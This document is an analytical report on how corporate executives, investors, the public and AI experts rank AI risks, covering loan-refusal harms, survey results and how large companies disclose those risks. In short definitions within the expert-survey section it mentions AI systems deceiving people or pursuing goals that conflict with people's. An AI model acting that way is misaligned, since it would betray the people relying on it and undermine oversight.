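# When firms and affected people rank AI risks differently: whose ranking drives safety spending

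## Deployers, affected parties and what it means to rank risks

Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in many ways, such as leaking records, making false statements, making unfair decisions and cutting jobs. No company has the money or staff to guard against all of these risks equally, so each company ranks them. Its executives may rank them differently from its customers, workers, investors and regulators. When the rankings differ, whose ranking determines how the company spends its money on safety?

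A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications is an ordinary case. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (European Banking Authority, 2025) reports that 92% of banks in the European Union were deploying AI of some kind. The bank's system reads an application, estimates the chance that the applicant will default, and recommends a decision. If the system leaks applicants' financial records, the applicants suffer, but the bank also bears much of the cost, because it must pay investigators, notify customers and perhaps pay a fine, and it loses some customers. If the system instead refuses a woman who would have repaid, she loses whatever the loan would have made possible. The bank loses the profit on one loan, and it never learns of its mistake because she has no loan to repay or default on.

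A field experiment in South Africa gives some idea of how much a loan refusal can affect an applicant. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a lender whose loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work than the other marginal applicants and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the household, though they also showed some signs of greater stress. Officers approved only 53% of the selected applicants, so the effect on people who actually got a loan was probably larger. The lender made money on the extra loans, but much less than on its usual ones. When it refused a marginal applicant, it therefore gave up a small profit, while the applicant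 became, on average, less likely to keep a job.

These borrowers were working poor, had few other places to borrow, and took four-month loans at about 200% a year. In a richer country, someone refused a car loan by one bank can often try another. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, found that randomly approving people for digital loans in Nigeria substantially improved their well-being, but those loans were also small and expensive. The direction of the result probably applies to other lending better than its size does.

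### The parties

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that uses such a system in its operations, products or services. In the loan case, the developer might be a software firm and the deployer the bank. The user is whoever works with the system directly, such as the loan officer who reads the score. An affected party is anyone a deployed system can harm, including users, customers, workers and people who never chose to deal with it. The refused applicant and her husband, whose salary appears in her file, are both affected parties. If he has no contract or customer relationship with the bank, he is also a third party. A regulator is a public body that writes or enforces the rules, such as a banking supervisor.

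The applicant is easily overlooked among these roles. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. One of the 272 experts asked for a further category for people on the receiving end of AI-enabled services. This expert wrote that a bank is highly vulnerable to bias in its AI, but the person who does not get the loan is extremely vulnerable, and "That person is not the AI user." The study did have a category that fits this person, "affected stakeholder". The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 3* defines the deployer and the "provider", roughly a developer that brings a system to market or into service under its own name. The article uses the phrase "affected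 persons" without defining it, although the Act's scope expressly includes such persons, according to the copy in the legal archive AGORA. An earlier draft, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined the phrase.

One company can hold several roles. A bank that trains its own scoring model is both developer and deployer, and under the Act's *Recital 83* it should meet the duties of each role. As the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Zooming in on AI*, a deployer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider and takes on much heavier duties, even if the software stays the same. The high-risk duties for systems that score individuals' creditworthiness begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*.

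### Four meanings of "ranking"

People can rank risks by how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how much it worries them, or how urgently they want money spent on it. The same person can order the risks differently on each of these measures. Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot that sometimes misstates loan terms, and a single applicant answers four questions about three risks. All the figures are invented.

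| Risk | Chance that it happens to her this year | Cost to her if it does | Her worry, from 1 to 10 | Her division of an extra $100 of the bank's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misstates terms | 20% (1st) | $20 (3rd) | 3 (3rd) | $35 (2nd) |
| Wrongful refusal | 4% (2nd) | $2,000 (1st) | 6 (2nd) | $15 (3rd) |
| Data leak | 1% (3rd) | $300 (2nd) | 8 (1st) | $50 (1st) |

No two columns give the same ranking, but she has not contradicted herself. She may dread a leak because strangers would hold her records and she could do nothing about it. She may give the chatbot more money than the refusals because she thinks the chatbot is cheap to fix and doubts that any amount would make the scoring fairer. Urgency depends on beliefs about remedies, and about who ought to pay for them, that the other three columns leave out.

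The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If we multiply the two, wrongful refusal has an expected cost of $80 a year, the chatbot $4 and the leak $3, which gives a fifth ranking. The severity column also depends on whose costs it records. If the bank's risk manager had filled it in with costs to the bank, the leak would rank first by a wide margin, and a single refusal would count for very little.

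Real respondents diverge in the same way. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th of 24 risks when experts named their top three concerns, but 20th by severity. Part of that gap may come from the method, because all the experts answered the question about concern, while only those with relevant expertise rated a given risk's severity. The severity score also reflected likelihood, since experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues asked the panel only about danger, not about what each risk would cost to reduce, and they say that a moderate risk with an easy fix might call for a different response from a catastrophic one that nobody can mitigate.

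Psychologists who study risk disagree about whether worry predicts a demand for action. Sjöberg concluded in 1999 that people judge the size of a risk mostly by its probability, but demand its reduction mostly according to how severe the consequences would be. A reply, *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all*, objects that an extensive literature finds perceived risk to be a strong predictor of the wish to reduce it, and attributes his results to peculiarities in the design of his studies. The link can fail in particular groups. Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo found that the youngest adults in their study worried more than older ones about injury in private transport, yet asked for less to be done about it. It is therefore safer to measure worry and demand for action separately than to infer a demand for spending from a question about concern.

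### Stated and revealed rankings

All the answers in the table are stated rankings, meaning the order in which people place risks in a survey. A revealed ranking is the order implied by what an organisation discloses, regulates, mitigates or pays for.

A stated ranking is good evidence of what people will put first when given a particular question and list, but weaker evidence of why. According to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), most studies of how the public perceives AI risk ask for a general rating without finding out what it is based on. A stated ranking also doesn't show who bears the harm. An applicant who is refused may not know that a model made the decision, let alone that the decision was wrong. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people around the world consistently put cybersecurity first and generally rate bias and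 inaccuracy lower, even though they are the ones a biased or inaccurate system would turn away.

Revealed rankings have the advantage of reflecting what firms actually spend money on. The reasoning behind them comes from economics. Karlan and Zinman apply it to borrowers, arguing that a consumer borrows only if she expects to benefit. They also give the standard objection, which is that people with biased judgement may borrow too much. Similarly, if a bank spends $5 million on preventing leaks and $500,000 on preventing wrongful refusals, it may care more about leaks. But encryption may cost more than statistical testing, the law may require only one of them, or the bank may have misjudged how often its refusals are wrong. Inferring a ranking from spending is safer when the risks cost about the same to reduce and the law leaves the firm free to choose.

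Some evidence falls between the two kinds. When a company says it tests its models, it is describing its conduct, but the description may be incomplete or flattering. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), a survey by an organisation that polls Americans about corporate behaviour, compares the worker protections that investors and the public call critical with those that corporate leaders say their companies provide. The leaders' answers describe company conduct, but they are still survey responses.

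### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is money and staff time used to prevent, detect or repair harm from AI systems. Company accounts seldom have a line that matches this definition. Just Capital asked what share of AI investment, excluding infrastructure, companies should devote to "AI safety", but its report does not define the phrase, so two respondents who both answered 5% may have had different activities in mind.

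General cybersecurity is the largest doubtful item, because a firewall protects everything the bank runs, including the loan system, and the bank would need one even if it had no AI.

Only some spending on legal compliance counts as safety spending. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that the lender Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule turns away one group more often than another. Such testing satisfies fair-lending law and also protects applicants, so its cost counts as safety spending. The $2.5 million that Earnest agreed to pay the state does not count, because a penalty by itself neither prevents nor repairs harm, even if it influences other lenders.

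Accuracy testing is harder to classify. A bank tests its credit model mainly to avoid bad loans, and a check against past loans will catch many of those. The check will miss wrongful refusals, because refused applicants have no repayment record to check against. The South African lender could learn about its wrongful refusals only by approving some of the applicants it would have refused, chosen at random. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary of the same experiment, gives learning about these refusals as one of the reasons for running it. A bank can therefore spend heavily on accuracy testing and do little for the applicants it wrongly turns away.

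Deciding which items count as safety spending can reverse the ranking of risks inferred from a firm's budget. Suppose a bank spends $8 million a year on general cybersecurity, $300,000 on probing its AI systems for security weaknesses, $1 million on checking the accuracy of its credit model, and $400,000 on testing that model for unfair refusals. If everything counts, the bank spends $8.3 million on preventing leaks and $1.4 million on preventing unfair refusals. If the only work that counts is work that exists because of the AI and serves mainly to protect people, it spends $300,000 on leaks and $400,000 on refusals. A figure for safety spending is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which items it includes, and the most useful accounts would separately list items that also serve other purposes.

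### When a ranking drives spending

Applicants' ranking drives the bank's spending if a change in how they rank wrongful refusal would cause the bank to spend a different amount on it, with the other causes of the budget held fixed. Evidence for this kind of claim would be a budget that changes when one group's ranking changes and those other causes stay the same.

A match between a group's ranking and a firm's budget does not show that the ranking drove the spending. After a notorious leak at a rival, a bank's customers, executives and investors may all move leaks to the top of their lists, and the bank may raise its security budget in the same month. The leak could explain all of these changes, even if no group influenced another. Spending can also influence rankings, as when a bank advertises its security and so teaches its customers to think about hackers.

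Random assignment deals with both problems. In the South African experiment, a computer chose randomly among marginal applicants, so the two groups differed on average only in whether they were chosen, and Karlan and Zinman could attribute the later gap in employment to that choice. A comparable test for safety spending would give a random half of a group of banks good evidence of how their applicants rank the risks, then compare the two halves' budgets for each risk the next year. This would show whether learning the ranking changes spending, a slightly narrower question than whether the ranking itself does. Where nobody can run such a trial, the next best evidence is an event that changes one group's ranking at some firms but not at similar ones.

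An analyst should hold fixed only the causes that would have changed the budget anyway, such as a new statute, a fall in the price of testing, or a bad year for profits. Applicants angry about refusals might affect a bank's budget by complaining to a regulator, which then threatens to sue, so the bank pays for testing. An analyst who compared only banks under equal pressure from regulators would exclude this route and wrongly conclude that the applicants had no effect. More than one group can pass the test, in which case the analyst should compare how far the budget moves for each.

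Repeated surveys provide only part of the evidence the test requires. In Just Capital's polling, the share of investors highly concerned about AI safety and security fell from 62% to 50% and then returned to 62% between the autumn of 2025 and April 2026. Views on how much companies should spend on safety stayed roughly stable over that period. The latest wave included only about a hundred investors, so some of the swing in concern may be chance. The poll also recorded only what investors thought companies should spend, not companies' actual budgets.

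## How executives, investors, workers and the public rank AI risks in surveys

Two groups can disagree about the order of AI risks or about how much to worry about them. If executives put disinformation above job losses while the public does the reverse, they disagree about order. If both put disinformation first but a much larger share of the public worries about it, they disagree about intensity. A firm that wanted to follow the public would move money between risks in the first case and spend more overall in the second. Some gaps are neither kind, because they shrink or reverse when the question is worded differently.

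### Just Capital's three waves

Few pollsters put the same questions about AI risk to executives, investors and the public. Just Capital had done so three times by April 2026. It published the first results in *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) and the second in *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026).

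| | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate leaders | 111 | 103 | 105 |
| Investors | 98 | 100 | about 100 |
| Public | 2,052 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of adults excluded by screening | none | 28% | 20% |

Most of the corporate leaders were top executives, and all worked for organisations with at least 500 employees. With about 100 people in a group, chance alone can move a percentage by up to ten points either way, even in a random sample. These leaders were recruited through a company that supplies clients with expert consultants, so they may also differ from other executives in ways the margin of error doesn't measure.

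Just Capital's investor sample changed between the first two survey waves. The autumn investors had registered for a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, whereas NewtonX, a market research company, recruited the later ones. Any change in investors' answers between the autumn and January may therefore be due to the different sample.

The public sample also changed. From January, it included only adults who used AI or had some interest in using it or learning about it. The share of public respondents who expected AI to be a net positive for society rose from 58% in the autumn to 66% in January, but the screening could explain the whole rise. If 37% of the excluded adults would have agreed, the January figure for all adults would still have been 58%. Just Capital warns that changes in the public's answers between these two waves indicate a direction at most.

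### Which risks come first

Just Capital asked people to rate their concern about several broad issues from 1 to 10, and counted 8 or more as high concern. Safety and security came first in every group and every wave. In the autumn, 62% of investors, 53% of the public and 46% of corporate leaders were highly concerned about it. All three groups put social stability second and American competitiveness third, so they ranked these broad issues in the same order.

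The agreement doesn't show that respondents had the same harms in mind, because in January the safety category covered "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences arising from AI systems", which describes almost any harm. A bank executive thinking of a data leak and a loan applicant thinking of a wrongful refusal could both give it a 9.

Corporate leaders, investors and the public ranked specific safety threats differently when Just Capital gave them a list of five in the autumn. Among corporate leaders, 65% put disinformation first or second and 49% put malicious use there, but only 21% chose loss of control and 15% environmental impact. Investors favored the same threats, even more heavily. The public spread its answers almost evenly over four of the five threats, which drew about 43% each on average. Newsio's *AI's potential excites executives and investors but general public remains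 skeptical* (2025), a news report on the poll, lists loss of control and environmental impact among the public's fears.

The even spread in the autumn result shows that the public had no common ranking of the risks, but individuals may well have had firm ones. Each respondent placed two of the five threats at the top, so a perfectly even split would give each threat 40%. That could happen if people found all the threats equally frightening, which is how Just Capital interprets the result. But it could also happen if some people feared disinformation and malicious use above all, while others most feared loss of control and damage to the environment. If so, a company that divided its budget evenly to match the average might please very few of them.

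By January the groups agreed on the top two threats, misinformation and malicious use, and they agreed again in April. But Just Capital had also changed the list, moving environmental harm to the broad issues and adding inaccurate outputs, data security breaches, poor data governance and the erosion of human oversight. Loss of control dropped in the ranking, which Just Capital suggests may reflect greater realism about near-term risks. A simpler explanation is that someone afraid of AI systems that nobody controls could now choose the erosion of human oversight instead, which would divide responses between the two options. The new options and the screening of the public may explain the convergence between leaders and the public as much as any change of mind does.

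A comparison of the public with AI experts gives better evidence that groups rank the risks differently. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences. Most of them probably do not set a company's safety budget, and their answers represent only the experts who replied. The table gives the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about four risks.

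| Risk | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Experts' concern about bias is 30 points higher than their concern about job loss, while the public is equally concerned about both. Greater general anxiety among the public cannot explain this difference, because the public is no more worried than experts about bias or inaccurate information.

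*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) also found that people who build AI rank values differently from the public. The study surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 175 AI practitioners and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data. Each respondent picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly resembled the public. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often.

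Yet when respondents rated values separately in particular settings, practitioners rated most of them lower than the public did. They rated fairness somewhat lower, although they ranked it higher. Practitioners can therefore appear to care more or less about fairness than the public does, depending on whether a survey uses rankings or ratings.

In one setting, a bank's AI system automatically rejects thousands of loan applications. Respondents as a whole tended to put fairness ahead of accurate predictions for the bank, but did the opposite for a medical system. When fairness conflicted with privacy, most people in every group chose privacy. This is relevant to the choice between preventing wrongful refusals and preventing leaks, although the question was about collecting sensitive data rather than losing it.

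The practitioners' enthusiasm for fairness may partly reflect who answered the survey. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter. Of the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this political difference accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap over fairness. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) later used interviews to explore why people who build AI agents put some values before others.

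### How strongly each group worries

Executives worry much less than consumers about some AI risks, according to *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), by the accounting and consulting firm EY. In March and April 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries who had some responsibility for AI and worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It compared their answers with those of consumers in another EY study and found that 58% of consumers, but only 23% of executives, worried that organisations fail to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI. Failure to comply with AI policies and regulations worried 52% of consumers and 23% of executives. Even so, 63% of the executives thought their views were well aligned with consumers'.

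Chief executives were an exception, with an average level of concern of 38% across EY's responsible AI principles, compared with 53% for consumers and between 23% and 28% for other senior roles. They were also the least likely to say that their organisation had strong controls for fairness and bias, at 18% against an average of 33% among senior executives. This may be because chief executives answer for failures in every department, while technology chiefs who rate the company's controls are partly rating their own work.

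There are reasons to doubt the size of the gap EY reports. Both published items concern misconduct by organisations, so executives were judging companies much like their own. The two sets of answers also come from separate surveys. EY sells assurance and consulting services, so it stands to gain if companies conclude that their controls are weak and that they have misread their customers.

Just Capital's polls don't show a gap as large as EY's. In the autumn, 46% of leaders were highly concerned about safety and security, seven points below the public, a difference that chance could produce. If leaders had been half as likely as the public to be highly concerned, the figure would have been about 26%, and even a small sample would probably have shown the gap. In January, leaders were five points more likely than the public to be highly concerned. EY and Just Capital asked about different things,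 so both results could be right, but EY's finding that executives worry half as much as consumers does not extend to AI risk in general.

Pew's survey shows why a broad question can exaggerate a difference in worry. In 2024, 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts, but this question measures the balance between worry and enthusiasm. Experts were about as worried as the public about bias and inaccurate information, yet 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Many experts seem to see similar harms but expect much larger benefits.

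Public opinion on that question has barely moved since. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026, and 52% were more concerned than excited. That share had jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The 2026 survey covered only the public, so it cannot show whether the gap with experts has narrowed.

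Investors' answers have varied more. The share highly concerned about social stability fell from 58% in the autumn to 38% in January, then rose to 55% in April, so a company that set its priorities by this poll would have revised them twice in seven months. Just Capital's wording of "social stability" covers lower demand for labour, falling wages and inequality. The change of recruiter could explain the fall but not the rise, which is also rather large for chance.

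### Job losses

Companies and the public seem furthest apart on the risk of job losses, but the direction of the gap depends on the question. The last row of the table comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which executives and employees answered the same questions.

| Question | Executives or experts | Public or employees |
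|---|---|---|
| Will AI replace workers and eliminate jobs? (Just Capital, autumn 2025, as reported by Newsio) | 20% of corporate leaders | Nearly half of the public |
| Are large-scale job losses the most likely outcome in the next two to three years? (Just Capital, January 2026) | 13% of corporate leaders | 30% of the public |
| Will AI have a negative effect on unemployment? (Just Capital, January 2026) | 72% of corporate leaders | 57% of the public |
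| Will AI lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years? (McClain and colleagues, 2024) | 39% of experts | 64% of the public |
| How will AI change the number of employees at your firm over the next three years? (Yotzov and colleagues, 2025–26) | Down 1.2%, say US executives | Up 0.5%, say US employees |

In January, corporate leaders were less likely than the public to predict mass job losses but more likely to expect AI to worsen unemployment. These answers are compatible. Most leaders (55%) thought the most likely outcome was fewer entry-level positions, with higher skill requirements for the jobs that remained. That would leave more young people out of work without any large layoffs.

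By April the share predicting large-scale losses had risen to 22% among leaders and 20% among investors, while the public stayed at 30%. Just Capital describes the change among leaders as a 70% jump, but in a sample this size it amounts to about ten people and could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the public has become more pessimistic about the longer term. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The public is less pessimistic than experts about some occupations. In 2024, 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, though about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

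The survey by Yotzov and colleagues contradicts the idea that affected people always fear a harm more than the firms that cause it. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, a far larger sample than Just Capital's, and three central banks helped run it. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years, and those in the United States expected a cut of 1.2%. About 3,000 American employees answered the same question in December 2025 and on average expected an increase, which put their forecast 1.7 percentage points above that of American executives.

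The averages are approximate because respondents chose between bands, such as a fall of less than 5% or of more than 5%, which the researchers counted as 2.5% and 7.5%. Most executives, 63%, expected no effect. Still, the executives' forecasts deserve some weight, because in earlier rounds of the American and British surveys, firms that forecast faster employment growth tended to grow faster over the following year.

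Executives may also know about job cuts that their staff cannot easily see. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected cuts how they would make them, and about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people. Current employees may not notice vacancies that never open, and the employee survey does not include the people who would have filled them.

Affected people can underestimate a risk to themselves, which complicates any plan to let them set a firm's priorities. An executive who predicts job cuts may not rank them as a risk, because the firm saves the wages and may count the predicted cuts as a benefit in its budget.

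### Environmental damage

The answers about the environment show a similar reversal, with investors more likely than the public to expect harm but less likely to be highly concerned about it. In April 2026, 57% of investors and 35% of the public told Just Capital that AI would have a negative effect on the environment. But only 35% of investors were highly concerned about environmental harm from AI, compared with 41% of the public. (The change that Just Capital prints beside the investors' 35% implies that the figure should be 25%, which would widen the gap.)

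Corporate leaders' answers also depended on the question format. In the autumn, when leaders had to choose their top two safety threats, only 15% chose environmental impact. In January, when they could rate it separately, 43% were highly concerned, compared with 36% of the public. The share of leaders expecting a negative effect rose from 34% in the autumn to 55% in January, then fell to 47% in April. Just Capital's April summary compares the 47% with the autumn's 34% and describes concern as rising, but omits the drop since January.

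Corporate leaders also did not always plan for the risks that concerned them. In the autumn, a third expected environmental damage, but only 17% included environmental impact in their AI plans, and 42% said it was not part of their strategy.

### Separating real gaps from wording

Survey results can depend more on the pollster than on the group surveyed. In April 2026, 70% of Just Capital's public sample expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years. Two months earlier, only 16% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) expected a positive effect on society and 40% expected a negative one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). Screening explains some of this difference but probably not most of it, because Just Capital's figure was already 58% before the screening began. In that first wave, the other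 42% expected a net negative, whereas 44% of Pew's respondents chose neither a positive nor a negative effect. Many people who expect mixed effects were probably counted as optimists by Just Capital and as undecided by Pew.

The public's ranking of risks depends just as much on the options a survey offers. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey that ranks Americans' fears of every kind. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, while AI replacing people at work came much lower, though still in the top 25. This ranking may understate worry about job losses, because people who fear for their jobs may well have expressed that fear in their answer about the economy.

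The best-supported difference in how groups rank AI risks is between experts and the public over jobs and human connection. Both groups rated the same items, the samples were large, and the difference disappears on other risks. The autumn difference between corporate leaders and the public over loss of control is also too large to be chance, but Just Capital changed its list before anyone could confirm it. Among differences in how strongly groups feel, the one in general enthusiasm for AI is well established, but EY's claim that executives worry half as much as consumers rests on one comparison by an interested party. The disagreements over unemployment and environmental damage depend most on question wording, since in both cases the group that looks more worried on one question looks less worried on another.

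## Which AI risks companies disclose and which ones regulators single out

A company's annual report is better evidence of how it ranks AI risks than an executive's survey answer. The survey answer commits the company to nothing, while shareholders can sue over a serious omission from the report and journalists can quote an admission in it. Laws also reveal rankings, since a legislature that restricts one use of AI and leaves another alone has chosen between them. Neither annual reports nor laws show whether the rankings are sensible, but the Delphi study of 272 experts offers an imperfect outside comparison.

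### How experts ranked 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 74 earlier frameworks. They could revise their ratings in the second and third rounds, and 214 completed all three.

The experts judged severity over the five years to late 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3, "substantial", meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. Because the experts could spread their points over several levels, the same average score can reflect different beliefs. An expert who is certain of severe harm scores the risk 4, and so does one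 who sees even odds of substantial and catastrophic harm.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

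Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking that could let an AI system cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. Competitive dynamics means developers or states race to deploy AI and neglect safety. Power centralization means whoever controls advanced AI gains wealth and power at other people's expense.

The severity scores of these five risks are too close to tell apart, but their chances of catastrophe differ more. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities on average, but the experts gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe, so they mostly expect it to do harm in the middle of the scale. The experts gave all these figures assuming that nobody adds new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, they lowered the chance of catastrophe to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics.

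The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible each is for addressing it. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as loan applicants, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility. They assigned the most responsibility to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and to developers of general-purpose AI models. They rated those developers only moderately to highly vulnerable.

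These estimates are opinions and may be too high. The experts study AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same. But between 34 and 163 specialists rated each risk, so an unusually anxious group could raise its own subject's rank.

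The severity levels may also not be comparable across kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also think much of the disagreement about responsibility is about values, so more evidence would not settle it.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

The same research group then checked whether companies publicly recognise these risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Each randomly drawn company represents nine in that range, so the full sample gives an estimate for the largest 1,000. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies and reviewed their designs, though the researchers say it had no influence on the results.

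The researchers searched each company's website in January and February 2026, collected its latest annual report, and used AI agents to look for documents elsewhere. In June they reached 173 companies by email to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The search produced 539 documents. A language model then classified the passages that mentioned AI or a related term and marked any that acknowledged a risk. A vague reference to privacy concerns counted only if the company linked it to AI. Human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk.

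Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus eight points. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), ahead of weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). The researchers searched for the creativity risk partly with terms about copyright and rights in training data, so some of those companies may have been more concerned about lawsuits than about harm to artists.

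Only four of the top 100 companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities as a risk, three acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's. None acknowledged power centralization, competitive dynamics, the loss of a shared sense of reality, or the welfare of AI systems.

Companies did not tend to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe. The rank correlation between the companies' and experts' orderings was −0.16, where 1 means identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 opposite orders. The comparison covers only 23 risks, because the researchers left out AI welfare. The 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the true relation could be anything from fairly strongly inverse to weakly positive, but the orderings probably don't match closely. The experts also saw smaller differences between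 risks than the companies' documents suggest, with estimates of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm ranging only from 29% to 54%.

The vulnerability of a company's sector was a better predictor. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point higher probability that a company acknowledged the risk (interval 4.0 to 10.8). Part of this link could come from companies in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, because they may simply write more about AI. Experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 22 of the 23 risks, and its companies acknowledged 7.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for the whole top 100.

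But the pattern also holds among the 21 finance and insurance companies alone. On average, about 15% of them acknowledged each risk to which experts rated their sector extremely vulnerable, compared with about 5% for each risk rated one step lower. About 52% acknowledged fraud and 48% discrimination, the category closest to the wrongly refused loan. None acknowledged unequal performance, such as a credit model that makes more mistakes about women than about men, although experts also rated finance extremely vulnerable to it. The experts rated how much a sector itself would suffer, so the pattern shows that companies attend to their own industry's exposure, which may differ from their customers'.

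Saeri and colleagues found no such link with responsibility. Experts gave general-purpose developers primary responsibility for both misalignment and discrimination. Of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, however, two acknowledged misalignment and 11 acknowledged discrimination. Deployers' highest responsibility score was for failures that arise when several AI systems interact, but only 1% of deployers acknowledged that risk.

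The choice of companies and documents may exaggerate the developers' silence. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they were not publicly listed. The researchers also excluded model cards, where developers describe individual models and often discuss dangerous capabilities.

### Why silence does not prove inaction

A company that acknowledges no AI risk may still be working to reduce some. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described precautions without naming a risk from the list. A company may stay silent to keep its methods from rivals, or because it fears an admission will help someone who sues it. It may also report the work under another heading. For example, a bank that tests its credit model for unfair refusals could describe this as compliance with fair-lending law without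 mentioning AI, and the coders would not have counted it.

A company's acknowledgement of a risk is equally weak evidence that it is acting on it. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental reporting which found that companies sometimes disclose a problem instead of changing what they do. Companies in the sample rarely said which risk a given measure was meant to reduce, so the researchers had to abandon their plan to match measures to risks. Readers of public documents therefore cannot tell whether a bank that doesn't mention a risk tests its model thoroughly or never tests it.

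### Risks to the company in annual filings

Annual filings show more clearly whose losses companies have in mind when they write about AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed by over 7,000 companies with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not when describing their business.

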